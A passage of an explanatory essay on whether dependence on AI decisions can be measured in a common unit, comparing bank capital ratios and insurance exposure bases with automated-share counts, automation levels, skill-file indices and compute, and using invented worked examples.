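# Is There a Common Unit for Measuring Dependence on AI Decisions?

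## How a bank capital ratio works, and what a measure of AI delegation would need

Organisations increasingly let AI systems make decisions that people used to make, such as whether an applicant gets a loan, which patient a doctor sees first, or whether a family qualifies for a benefit. There is no agreed unit for measuring how much a company, a sector or a whole society depends on these decisions. A lender can report how many applications its software decided, and a hospital can report how many patients its software ranked, but the sum of the two figures is hard to interpret.

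Bank regulators faced a similar problem. A bank holds government bonds, mortgages, company loans and many more obscure assets, which can lose value for different reasons. Regulators can still limit the danger with a single fraction, the capital ratio, because everything in it is measured in money. Whether anything could play the same role for AI decisions depends on what money does in that fraction, which is easiest to see with a small invented bank.

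### A small bank

A bank's assets are what it owns and what others owe it, mostly loans and bonds. Its liabilities are what it owes to others, mostly deposits. Subtract the liabilities from the assets and the remainder is the bank's capital, which is the owners' stake. An exposure is an amount the bank stands to lose if something it holds goes bad. The invented bank has three kinds of exposure:

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
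|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | $600m | 0% | $0m |
| Home mortgages | $200m | 50% | $100m |
| Loans to companies | $200m | 100% | $200m |
| Total | $1,000m | | $300m |

Depositors have put in $960m, so capital is $40m, all of it ordinary shareholders' money. The risk weight is a multiplier that makes riskier exposures count for more. The table uses the US weights given in the Congressional Research Service's primer *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), which are 0% for Treasury bonds, 50% for most home mortgages and 100% for most lending to companies.

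Two ratios follow. The capital ratio divides capital by risk-weighted assets, which gives 40 / 300, or 13.3%. The leverage ratio divides capital by total exposure with no weights at all, which gives 40 / 1,000, or 4.0%. (Real banks also add amounts for market and operational risk to the first denominator, and off-balance-sheet commitments to the second. The small bank has none of these.)

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international minimums for both ratios, which national regulators write into their own rules. It developed its current package, Basel III, in response to the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* requires core capital, mainly common shares and retained profits, of at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. Broader definitions of capital must reach 6% and 8%, and every bank carries a further buffer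 of 2.5%. The committee's *Leverage ratio* chapter sets a minimum of 3% for the unweighted ratio.

Now suppose that $15m of the company loans default and become worthless. Assets fall to $985m. The bank still owes its depositors $960m, so capital falls to $25m. Risk-weighted assets also fall, to $285m, because the bank writes off the loans. The capital ratio is now 25 / 285, or 8.8%, and the leverage ratio is 25 / 985, or 2.5%.

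A loss of 1.5% of the bank's assets has destroyed well over a third of its capital. Depositors have lost nothing, which is the purpose of capital. The bank still meets all three risk-weighted minimums, though it has used part of its buffer, but it fails the leverage minimum. The results differ because the $600m of government bonds counts for zero in the risk-weighted denominator and in full in the leverage denominator. Regulators want both ratios. The Congressional Research Service explains that without weights, a bank would have a reason to hold more risky assets, since safe ones would require just as much capital. But weights can be wrong, and before 2008 banks bought large amounts of highly rated mortgage securities that paid more than other assets with the same weight. The unweighted ratio is a crude check on such errors.

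The ratios also trigger consequences without an official having to persuade anyone that the bank is unsafe. Under US rules, a bank with a leverage ratio below 3% counts as "significantly undercapitalized". It cannot make payouts to its shareholders, and within 45 days of becoming undercapitalised it must give its regulator a plan for restoring its capital.

### What money does in the ratio

A bank can add up unlike assets, such as a mortgage in Ohio and a Treasury bond, because each has a dollar value. Risk weights multiply those values, and the result is still in dollars. In an illustration from the Congressional Research Service, a bank with $100 of assets at a 20% risk weight needs $1.20 of capital under a 6% requirement. The weights are contested, but any weight needs an amount to multiply. A scheme that scored AI systems from one to five for severity would provide weights but not the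 amounts to apply them to.

Other people can also check a bank's figures. Banks use double-entry accounts, which record every transaction twice and require assets to equal liabilities plus capital. To hide the $15m loss, the invented bank would have to keep the bad loans on its books at a false value, and an auditor could check with the borrowers. Deposits are even harder to fake because each depositor has a record of the same sum. But if a lender reports that software decided 800,000 applications, no one else has to keep a matching record. The applicants know they received a decision, but usually not who or what made it.

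In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes Basel-style safety buffers for the AI systems that leading laboratories use internally, but acknowledges limits to the analogy with banking. AI capability is not a conserved quantity like a sum on a balance sheet, so there is "no accounting identity to audit". Mehta adds that no market continually reprices a laboratory's risk, and that nobody could lend to everyone in an emergency as a central bank does.

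Money also measures capital and exposure in the same unit, so a $15m loss uses up exactly $15m of capital. This is why dividing capital by exposure makes sense. A leverage ratio of 4% means that assets could lose 4% of their value before the owners' stake was gone. Reviewers per thousand automated decisions is also a ratio that can be calculated, and it might be useful, but no one can tell from it how much failure the organisation could survive.

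### The missing numerator

A delegation ratio would therefore need a denominator that measures how much decision-making an organisation has handed over to AI. The numerator, which is easier to forget, would measure whatever absorbs the failure when one of those decisions goes wrong.

Mehta's proposal shows how hard it is to build a comparable ratio for AI. It measures exposure by multiplying the computation used to train a model by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model acts and one for how many people and systems it reaches. As a buffer, it requires a laboratory with a high score to put more money, time and independent audits into safety, and to accept tighter operating controls. The score may well be a sensible trigger for these measures, but they are not capital in the banking sense, because they are not in the same units as the exposure and a failure does not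 use them up. A laboratory has as many audits after an accident as it had before. Mehta replies to this kind of objection that the scheme borrows the function of the Basel rules rather than their form, and that trial exercises would calibrate the metrics. The paper also grants that a critic could think the scheme looks rigorous but lacks the conditions that make ratios work in banking.

The numerator could also be a cash reserve that a lender holds to compensate people it wrongly refused. It could be reviewers with time to spare, staff who can still do the work if the software is switched off, or an appeal process that reverses bad decisions before the harm sets in. Each of these absorbs some failures and is useless for others. Money can repair most of the damage from a refused loan, but very little of the damage when triage software sends a patient to the back of the queue and the patient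 dies there. Defining the numerator therefore means identifying what an organisation holds in advance that a failed AI decision would use up, and establishing whether anyone can count it in the same unit as the decisions.

### What counts as delegation

Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision or take an action that a person otherwise would. A lender delegates when software approves or refuses a loan application and the letter goes out without a person making the decision. A loan officer who asks a language model to summarise the application, then reads the summary and decides, has used AI but has not delegated the decision.

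The dividing line is between recommending and acting. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a study of supply chains, draws a similar line between older decision-support tools, which mainly produce recommendations, and agentic systems, which start actions and carry them through. The study also warns against equating the authority an organisation gives a system with the system's autonomy. This matters for measurement because a short scoring script with almost no autonomy can have the authority to cut off someone's benefit, while a very capable research agent may have no authority over anything.

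*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation more strictly, as including a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. It normally excludes tasks simple enough for an ordinary software routine, which is useful because it keeps tools such as spell-checkers out of the count. Accountability is a worse criterion for a count. A lender can hand all its decisions to software and remain answerable for every one, so a count that required accountability to transfer would be zero.

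The amount of work an office delegates can also change separately from the number of decisions it delegates. For example, an office could triple the hours of work its software does without delegating any more decisions. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents, distinguishes how much of a task the AI performs, how much the person stays involved, and how much the AI directs the activity. Participants often described arrangements in which the AI did most of the work and a person kept authority at the important decision points.

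The definition is unclear in at least two places. The harder problem is determining who really made a decision that a person signed. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A manager who picks one of three options that a system has drawn up and framed has formal authority and possibly not much else. Counting decisions by who signed them will miss this. The words "would otherwise make" are also unclear. A fraud filter that scores every card payment makes millions of decisions that no bank would have paid people to make one by one. Read strictly, the definition excludes these decisions, even though a wrongly blocked card inconveniences its owner all the same. Whoever writes the counting rules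 has to settle such cases somewhat arbitrarily.

Delegation exposure is a separate quantity, the amount an organisation, sector or society has at stake in the decisions it delegates. A hospital that lets software sort emergency patients has far more exposure than one that lets software hand out parking permits, even if both delegate the same number of decisions.

### Why anyone wants a measure

If the worry is that a particular AI system makes mistakes, one can test that system without measuring total delegation to AI. The case for measuring the total rests on a different worry, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) states most fully.

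The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well partly because people control them explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. But it attributes this mostly to the fact that these systems have always needed people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages on what people want. If AI takes over the labour and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken together. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, need little from their citizens and become less accountable to them. It adds that one part of society can't be relied on to rescue another, because a firm that has gained economic power can use it to influence politics.

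All of this can happen without any AI system rebelling. Each replacement can make sense for whoever makes it, because a firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to a competitor that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss of influence as the "cumulative effect of many smaller shifts".

This argument rests on mechanism and analogy rather than measurement, and it depends heavily on the premise that AI will be able to replace people in almost every role. Many reasonable people doubt that premise or expect laws and markets to correct the drift. The measure would still be useful to them, because either side could use it to find out that it was wrong. The paper explicitly calls for such measures, including the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, AI's share of national output, and the complexity of legislation as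 a sign of whether people can still follow it. It also acknowledges that many of these systems have no outside reference point, and it leaves open how to tell helpful assistance from displacement and at what level the loss becomes critical.

The items on that list have different units: a fraction, a sum of money, some index of legal complexity. The paper does not try to combine them, and reporting them separately may be the best anyone can do. Yet its reasoning favours adding them up. If every shift is small and the danger lies in their sum, someone has to be able to calculate that sum, or at least tell whether it is rising.

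### What insurers ask of a unit

Insurers have worked on a humbler version of the problem for a century. They cannot know in advance what a customer will lose, so they choose some quantity that stands in for the risk and charge a rate on each unit of it. The quantity is the exposure base. For car insurance it is one car insured for one year, and for injuries at work it is usually the employer's payroll. Bouska (1989), in *Exposure Bases Revisited*, gives the underlying equation:

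number of exposure units × expected loss per unit = expected losses

An exposure base is only a proxy for risk. In Bouska's example, a car in a locked garage has almost no chance of a collision and the same car on a crowded street with a drunk driver has a high chance, but the insurer charges for the month regardless. Any unit for AI decisions would also be a proxy, and it would be unreasonable to reject one for averaging over periods of high and low risk.

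One of the three criteria Werner and Modlin give for choosing an exposure base, in the actuarial textbook *Basic Ratemaking*, is that it should be proportional to expected loss. The number of years a house is insured meets this criterion, because a house insured for two years has twice the expected loss of the same house insured for one. The value of the house does not quite meet it, because a $200,000 home is not necessarily twice as costly to insure as a $100,000 home. Dorweiler's *Notes on Exposure and Premium Bases* (1929) had set much the same requirement.

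The base should also be practical, meaning objective and inexpensive to obtain and verify. The textbook's example is insurance against defective products, where the natural base is the number of products in use. Lawnmower manufacturers know how many mowers they have sold but have little idea how many are still in use, so insurers base the charge on sales instead. Sales work well for a product used soon after purchase, such as a cup of coffee, but less well for one that may last years, such as a lawnmower. With AI too, the quantity most closely tied to harm could easily be one that nobody records.

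Lastly, the choice of base should take account of what the industry already uses. In the 1980s, critics pressed American insurers to base premiums on hours worked instead of payroll, which seemed unfair to unionised firms with higher pay scales. Hours made intuitive sense, but insurers kept payroll and adjusted other parts of the formula. They did so largely because they feared the transition, which would have required reworking several years of past data.

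Insurers use different bases for different kinds of insurance. They count cars, houses, payroll, floor space, doctors and, in at least one line that Bouska mentions, dead bodies. Actuaries don't add car-years to payroll; they use past claims to estimate an expected loss for each kind of unit, then add those losses in money.

### Five tests

Banking and insurance suggest tests for any proposed unit of delegation. Three of the tests below come from the actuaries' criteria, additivity comes from the balance sheet, and the last comes from both fields.

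1. Countable. An outsider can get the figure from records at a bearable cost, and two honest people who count the same organisation reach the same number.
2. Additive. The figure for two separate exposures together is the sum of their figures, as it is for two loans.
3. Comparable. A unit means roughly the same thing in a hospital as in a bank, and the same next year as this year. This is what remains of the insurers' respect for established practice when a field has no established practice yet: the reason for sticking to a base was that figures from different firms and years could stand side by side.
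4. Tied to harm. Other things being equal, twice the units should mean twice the expected harm.
5. Hard to lower without lowering delegation itself. Bouska passes on the rule that a base should be difficult for the insured to manipulate, and adds that it should be proof against the insurer's own underwriters as well. Asking drivers to estimate their annual mileage invites lies in a way that counting cars does not.

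Some of these properties are easy to confuse. Weight is countable, additive and comparable for any basket of mushrooms, but you can't use it to tell which basket will poison someone. A measure can also track harm very well inside one hospital and be meaningless outside it.

Money in a bank does well on the first three tests, and how well it does on the fourth depends on how accurate the risk weights are. It has done poorly enough on the fifth that regulators added the leverage ratio. The fifth test is likely to matter even more for AI, because Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to work harder to get around a rule the more valuable the delegation it forbids, whatever the law formally says.

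### Three invented organisations

The tests need something to work on. Take three organisations, all invented, with the following figures for one year:

| Organisation | Kind of decision | Decisions a year | Made by AI | Made by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | Grant or refuse a loan | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Hospital | Triage: how urgently a patient needs care | 200,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
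| Welfare office | Grant or refuse a benefit | 50,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 |

"Made by AI" means that the system, rather than a person, made the decision. The column includes decisions that someone later checked.

The three have no obvious ranking. The lender delegates by far the most decisions, and a typical mistake inconveniences an applicant or loses the lender some money. The welfare office delegates the fewest, but those are nearly all the decisions it makes, and a mistaken refusal can leave a family without income for months. At the hospital, people still make half of the decisions, but its worst errors are the only ones in the table that can kill someone within the hour.

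## Counting decisions: the share made by AI

The simplest measure to take from the table of three invented organisations is the automated share. It divides the decisions that AI makes without a person deciding by all decisions of that kind:

automated share = decisions made by AI / (decisions made by AI + decisions made by people)

The lender's share is 80%, the hospital's is 50% and the welfare office's is 90%. Adding up the columns first gives a combined share of 945,000 / 1,250,000, or 75.6%.

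People who want to track dependence on AI, including Kulveit and colleagues, often ask for the percentage of decisions made by AI, which looks easy to compare between a bank and a hospital. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what to count, and the counting rules can affect the percentage more than a real change in delegation would.

### What counts as one decision

Suppose the welfare office changes its case-management software. The old software recorded one decision per case, to grant or refuse. The new software records 20 steps per case, such as confirming an address, comparing declared income with tax records and deciding whether a document is missing. AI and people divide the steps in the same proportions as they divided the cases, so the office now reports 900,000 AI decisions out of 1,000,000. AI's share at the office is still 90%, but its share across all three organisations rises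 to 1,800,000 / 2,200,000, or 81.8%, even though claimants receive the same answers as before and clerks have handed no work over to AI.

The total moved because it is a weighted average of the three separate shares, and each organisation's weight is its fraction of all logged decisions. With one line per case, the weights are 80% for the lender, 16% for the hospital and 4% for the welfare office:

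0.80 × 80% + 0.16 × 50% + 0.04 × 90% = 75.6%

Splitting the welfare cases raises that office's weight from 4% to about 45%. If the hospital logs 20 steps per patient instead, the combined figure falls to 56.3%. Someone could put that figure almost anywhere between 50% and 90% by choosing how finely each organisation records its decisions.

This kind of splitting leaves the AI's share within a single organisation unchanged only if the AI's decisions and the people's decisions are split into the same number of parts. They often won't be, because software can log every step it takes while a clerk records only the outcome. If the welfare office logs 20 steps for each case its software handles and one line for each case a clerk handles, the AI's share becomes 900,000 / 905,000, or 99.4%. If it logs one line for each software case and 20 steps for each clerk case, the share is 45,000 / 145,000,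 or 31.0%.

Machine logs already produce counts of this size. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed more than 1 billion decisions that AI agents made in its research and engineering work in August 2026. About 30,000 agents were running on its most-used internal platform at any one time, which comes to roughly 1,000 decisions per agent per day. Each decision is a small action that an automated monitor screens before the agent carries it out. This is a sensible unit for Anthropic's purpose, which was to measure how often the monitor blocked something (about one time in 47,000). But adding that one month to the three invented organisations' whole year would bring the combined automated share to 99.97%.

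One could try to fix the size of a decision with a rule. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the AI research institute Epoch AI, lists tasks in AI research and development, splitting a task whenever its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times. Applied to the welfare office, this rule would separate checking an address from judging whether an illness prevents someone from working. It gives a reason to stop splitting, which most counts lack. However, it depends on a forecast, so two raters with different views of AI would draw up different lists. Epoch AI also accepts that others could reasonably choose finer or coarser tasks.

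Another possible rule is to count one decision for each outcome that reaches the affected person. This works well for loans and benefits, where the outcome arrives in a letter. It works less well in an emergency department, where a patient's place in the queue may change several times in an hour. It does not work in a research laboratory, where most decisions reach nobody outside the laboratory.

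### Which decisions belong in the total

Software also makes decisions that nobody made before. Suppose the lender starts using its software to review the credit limits of a million existing customers every year, which no employee ever did. If those reviews count alongside loan applications, the lender's automated share rises from 80% to 1,800,000 / 2,000,000, or 90%, although its staff still make the same 200,000 decisions. The words "of that kind" in the definition prevent this. The share for loans stays at 80%, and credit limits form a separate category, where the share is 100% from the first day. Under a strict reading of delegation, the reviews would not count at all, and neither would the fraud filter's checks on card payments.

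The total can also shrink. If the lender stops offering the complicated loans that its officers used to handle, and the officers' decisions fall to 100,000, the automated share rises to 88.9% even though the software decides no more applications than before. Epoch AI expects something similar in research, where AI systems that can pass results directly to each other may not need the summary memos that people write.

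The share also becomes less informative once it is high. If AI makes 95 of every 100 decisions in an office, and its decisions then increase tenfold while people's stay the same, its share rises only from 95% to 99.5%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treats this as a present problem in AI laboratories. It argues that measures such as the share of code written by AI, which exceeded 90% of the code merged at Anthropic by November 2026, have stopped being informative or soon will. Bank regulators avoid the problem because the denominator of the capital ratio is an amount of exposure. A share cannot replace that amount because it can barely change while an organisation delegates many times more.

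European law has settled the unit and the total for one kind of decision, an online platform's removal or restriction of a user's content. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires the platform to give a statement of reasons and send it to the DSA Transparency Database, a public database run by the European Commission. In one field the platform marks the decision as fully, partially or not automated, so anyone can calculate an automated share from the records.

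The total is incomplete, though, because the database covers only restrictions and has no entry for a post that software examined and left up. It is as if the lender counted only refusals. The law also exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, in effect bulk spam, where software probably makes most of the decisions. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, in *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They found many inconsistencies between the records and the platforms' own transparency reports, most of all at X, formerly Twitter. Reporting may have improved since then, but these figures disagreed even though the platforms had a legal duty to report, a fixed form and a public audience.

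The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, used a much larger unit in their 2024 survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. They asked firms about AI use cases, meaning purposes such as credit scoring or fraud detection. Of these use cases, 55% involved some automated decision-making and only 2% were fully autonomous. The 2% is a share of use cases and can't be read as a share of decisions. The invented lender's loan software is one use case whether it decides 800 applications or 800,000, so a sector could have very few fully autonomous use cases and still leave most of its decisions to them.

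### When a recommendation counts as a decision

"Partially automated" covers many different arrangements. Suppose the welfare office's software drafts a decision in 45,000 cases and a clerk approves each draft. The office's automated share is zero if decisions are classified by who signed them, but 90% if they are classified by who worked out the answer. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on whether the clerks exercise any judgement, which the log does not record.

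Anthropic has met the same difficulty in records of how people use Claude. When the company began publishing usage figures, its co-founder Jack Clark told Axios that the distinctions between delegating a task fully and "batting the ball back and forth" were subtle and only just emerging (*Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, 2025). To deal with this, the company's researchers sort conversations into five types and group these into two categories, automation and augmentation. Automation includes "directive" conversations, in which the user hands Claude a task and it completes the task with little further exchange. Augmentation covers conversations in which the user learns something, gets feedback or works through a task with Claude.

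Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, follow the split over a year. On the consumer service, automated conversations made up 41% of the sample in January 2025, 42% in March, 49% in August and 45% in November. Directive conversations rose from 27% to 39% and then fell to 32%. The researchers suggest that new features, such as file creation and persistent memory, may have led people to work with Claude more collaboratively in the autumn. Anthropic (2026) still sees a slow rise in automation over the whole period. That is a fair reading of the four samples, but a change in product design may have moved the figure by as much as half a year's trend.

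The categories also describe how a conversation went, not who made the decision. If a loan officer asks Claude to summarize an application and gets a good summary on the first try, the conversation is directive and is counted as automated, even though the officer still decides on the loan.

### Automation levels

If the trouble comes from forcing every case into "AI" or "person", an obvious repair is to allow degrees. Epoch AI's list does this for AI research. Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks, but its entries for computer scientists are too broad to be of much use here. (One of them is to analyse problems in order to develop solutions involving hardware and software.) Epoch AI therefore wrote its own list of more than 60 tasks in six categories, down to items such as watching a training run for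 signs of trouble. It rated each on a scale from 0 to 5, which Anthropic and others now write as AL0 to AL5, for "automation level":

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | All the work |
| AL1 | Occasional lookups, ideas or polishing | The work, much as before |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives most of it and reviews everything |
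| AL3 | Large chunks, under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| AL4 | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Anthropic adopted the scale for its R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to the index, Claude "led" (AL4) 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

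Anthropic used its own Claude models to judge how much of the work Claude had led and assign the levels. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the raw material as internal work records, including messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk in having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. It is hard to guess whether any error would overstate or understate Claude's share. The models might rate Claude's work too generously or miss what people contributed in unrecorded conversations. They might also overlook AI work that nobody mentioned on Slack.

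The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large for rater error alone to explain, but its exact size is uncertain. At least 64% of the work was at AL3 in August, just below the threshold, which depends on phrases such as "most of the task". A slightly more lenient reading of those phrases could move a lot of work above the threshold.

The levels improve on a yes-or-no count because a reader can see the cutoff and choose a different one. Anthropic's automated share in August was zero if only AL5 counts, 26% if AL4 also counts, and over 90% if AL3 does too. The strict definition used for the invented organisations, which requires that no person decides, would give zero. That seems too low, since a person who approves finished work has usually left many smaller decisions to the AI.

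But the levels are ranks, and the step from AL1 to AL2 need not equal the step from AL4 to AL5, so averaging them makes little sense. A laboratory with half its work at AL0 and half at AL4 has the same average as one with all its work at AL2, but only the first has handed much over to AI. The splitting problem also comes back, because measuring a "share of work" requires a rule for weighting small tasks against large ones.

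Pistillo and colleagues object that any company-wide share hides how AI-led tasks are distributed. In a company with 100 lines of research of equal size, AI might lead 26% of the tasks. If those tasks are spread evenly, people still lead most of the work in every line. If they are concentrated, AI may lead every task in 26 of the lines, with people only supervising. The company would report 26% in both cases. They therefore want companies to report levels for each category of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

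The 26% also doesn't show that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions such as safety assessments and deployment, though the paper's summary treats it as a sign that they are. AI can lead a quarter of the tasks without setting the general direction or making the consequential go/no-go decisions, and the paper's own review of public sources finds that people still do both.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of metrics rather than a single figure, because none of them tracks automation or its effects perfectly and each can make up for weaknesses in the others. One metric is the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, which narrows the count to the decisions people worry about most. Others are how researchers divide their time and what AI systems have permission to do. In one example, AI use in high-stakes decisions rises along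 with the number of defects found in AI-generated work, which would be more alarming than either increase alone. Someone still has to list the high-stakes decisions, but a short list is easier to agree on than a definition of every decision a laboratory makes.

The levels were written for AI laboratories, but a scale for the whole economy has to account for how much of the work AI can do in each industry. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) tries to do this for investors. Barr argues that a bank and a construction firm with the same AI maturity score are not in the same position, because much of the work on a building site is physical and varied in ways that current AI can't handle. The index therefore sets a ceiling for each industry, such as 4.26 for construction and 10.39 for investment banking, and measures how far a firm is from its industry's ceiling.

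This makes firms comparable in one sense but removes the information needed to measure delegation. A bank and a builder that are each halfway to their ceilings get the same score, though the bank has handed over roughly twice as much. The ceiling also rises as AI improves, so the score of a firm that changes nothing will fall. That is useful to an investor looking for unrealised profit, but a regulator would see a drop even though software still makes the same number of decisions.

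The 25-question survey that accompanies the index has a simpler defect for this purpose: its scale mixes AI-assisted and AI-automated decisions. A lender whose officers consult software on every loan can give the same answer as one whose software decides. Barr also acknowledges that some of the scores rest on the author's own rubric, and that nobody has yet established whether other raters would agree with them.

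### Counting what people have set up

All these measures depend on someone reporting or rating what an organisation does. Lee, Cheon and Kim looked for evidence that people leave behind anyway. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, begin by sorting the ways in which researchers have measured the exposure of occupations to AI. They describe four layers, each roughly contained in the one before:

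- Capability exposure is what AI could technically do.
- Availability exposure is what existing tools let people do with it.
- Observed exposure is what people actually use it for.
- Delegated exposure is what they have committed to it by building it into a regular workflow.

"Exposure" here refers to how far AI reaches into an occupation's tasks, and not to the amount at stake.

The layers can give very different results for the same job. In the observed layer, Anthropic found that Claude was used for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of the occupations in its sample. After Anthropic adjusted for how often Claude succeeded and how much of a worker's time each task took, radiologists and data entry keyers turned out to be more affected than the task count suggested, while teachers and software developers were less affected. Lee and colleagues also point out that a record of use may reflect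 an idle experiment as easily as real reliance.

Their Agentic Adoption Index therefore uses skill files. A skill file is a document in which someone tells an AI agent what a routine is for, when to use it and how to carry it out. Writing one takes some effort, so it is better evidence of an intention to delegate than a single question to a chatbot. The researchers started with about 3.8 million skill files, collected in July 2026 from public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They dropped files they could not retrieve, files with very short descriptions and files not in English, then used a language model to remove those unrelated to work. After they also removed duplicates, 887,568 files were left.

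They then converted each file's description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and did the same for 17,951 task statements from O\*NET. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so the researchers could calculate how closely the skill files matched each task. They averaged the results for each of 748 occupations, giving more weight to the tasks that matter most in the job.

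Before language models arrived, researchers expected machines to take over very different occupations from those that score highest on the index. The index also follows measures of what AI can technically do more closely than measures of everyday chatbot use. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that people will try a chatbot on anything because asking takes little effort, but they build an agent only where they expect it to work reliably. The index rises with pay among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but falls with pay among those that require a master's degree or more. The tasks in the latter jobs may be hard to specify in advance, or the professionals may have enough control over their work to leave it as it is. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

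Lee and colleagues designed the index to compare occupations and say that it should not be read on an absolute scale. The score measures resemblance between texts, so an occupation with twice the score of another has not necessarily delegated twice as many tasks. A skill file might run 10,000 times a day or never. Removing duplicates makes sense for finding out which tasks people have automated, but it also discards evidence of how many people have automated them. And the people who publish skill files are mostly technically skilled early adopters. The invented hospital would probably not post its triage rules on GitHub, so its 100,000 delegated decisions would not appear in the index.

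### The automated share against the five tests

An organisation with a good log and fixed rules can count its own automated decisions well enough, but an outsider has a harder time. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that other laboratories could reproduce Anthropic's index with their own data and have third parties validate the results. However, when the evaluation organisation METR prepared its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it had extensive access to the company to judge how much AI was speeding up research there, but could not publish all its evidence. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. A welfare office might be an easier place to start, because it has fewer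 trade secrets. For AI laboratories, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps published only as totals for the industry.

The shares are not additive, since 80%, 50% and 90% have no meaningful sum. The underlying counts can be added, but the total depends on how finely each organisation divides its work into decisions. Two lenders that both record one decision per application can add their counts, but a lender and a hospital have no natural common unit for a decision.

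The share does better on comparability when the comparison is narrow. If the welfare office keeps the same kind of records for three years and its share rises from 40% to 65% to 90%, it has almost certainly delegated more of that kind of decision. Likewise, if two welfare offices use the same form, the one with the higher share has almost certainly delegated more. If a welfare office and a hospital had equal shares, it would be hard to say what the two had in common.

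The count of AI decisions is a better guide to harm than the share. If the lender's software and staff each decide twice as many applications, the automated share is still 80%, but the count of AI decisions doubles. The expected harm from the software's mistakes also doubles, if the error rate and the kinds of loan stay the same. Actuaries look for this proportionality in an exposure base, but it holds only within one kind of decision. Comparing harm across kinds would require weighting each decision by its consequences.

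The automated share does worst on the fifth test, whether an organisation can lower the figure without delegating less. Dividing the clerks' work into more steps lowers it, as with the welfare office's 31.0%. A regulator could forbid that by prescribing the form of the log, but it would be harder to forbid approvals given with little scrutiny. The office could hire one clerk to approve all 45,000 of its software's decisions. In a working year of about 1,650 hours, the clerk would have just over two minutes for each case, and the office's automated share would fall from 90% to zero.

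## Counting computation: training compute and tokens

The welfare office's software reads the same files and does the same arithmetic whether or not a clerk signs off on the decisions, so the arithmetic may be the better thing to count. Computation, or compute, has a standard unit, the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind AI models perform in enormous numbers. The chips perform the same number of these operations whether a case is recorded as one step or 20.

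### Why compute appeals to regulators

Compute is physical. It needs chips, the chips draw electricity, and anyone who knows how many chips ran for how long can estimate the total. Suppose a developer trains a model for 30 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros), and the chips average 40% of their top speed. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the training takes

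10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2.6 million ≈ 10^25 FLOP

An inspector who wrongly assumed 30% or 50% of top speed would be off by a quarter. That error is much smaller than those in the last section, where the choice of log could multiply a count of decisions by 20.

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which bill them by the hour. The developer and the cloud company therefore both have a record of the same quantity, as a bank and its customer do for a deposit, whereas the lender's 800,000 decisions have no such second record. Only a few companies sell the most advanced chips or rent them out in bulk, so a regulator would have few places to look. A developer with its own data centre has no cloud company's records to check against, but it probably has an electricity supplier whose records could provide some check.

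California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The department should favour definitions that are simple to apply, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will cover them. A compute threshold does well on all three criteria. Developers can estimate their compute before training because they have to arrange for the chips, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists.

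### Training a model and running it

Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model, most of them performed before any customer relies on it. It gives a rough idea of how capable the model may be, because models trained with more compute tend to do more, other things being equal. Running the model also takes compute every time it reads a file or writes an answer, so the total depends on how much work people give it.

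Only the compute used to run a model, not to train it, could track how much an organisation delegates to it. Suppose the lender, the hospital and the welfare office all rent one model that took 10^25 FLOP to train. That figure would stay the same if the lender doubled its automated decisions or the hospital switched off its triage software. Assigning the whole figure to each organisation would count one training run three times. Dividing it among the model's users would be no better, since the lender's share would shrink whenever another user signed up.

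### Thresholds in law

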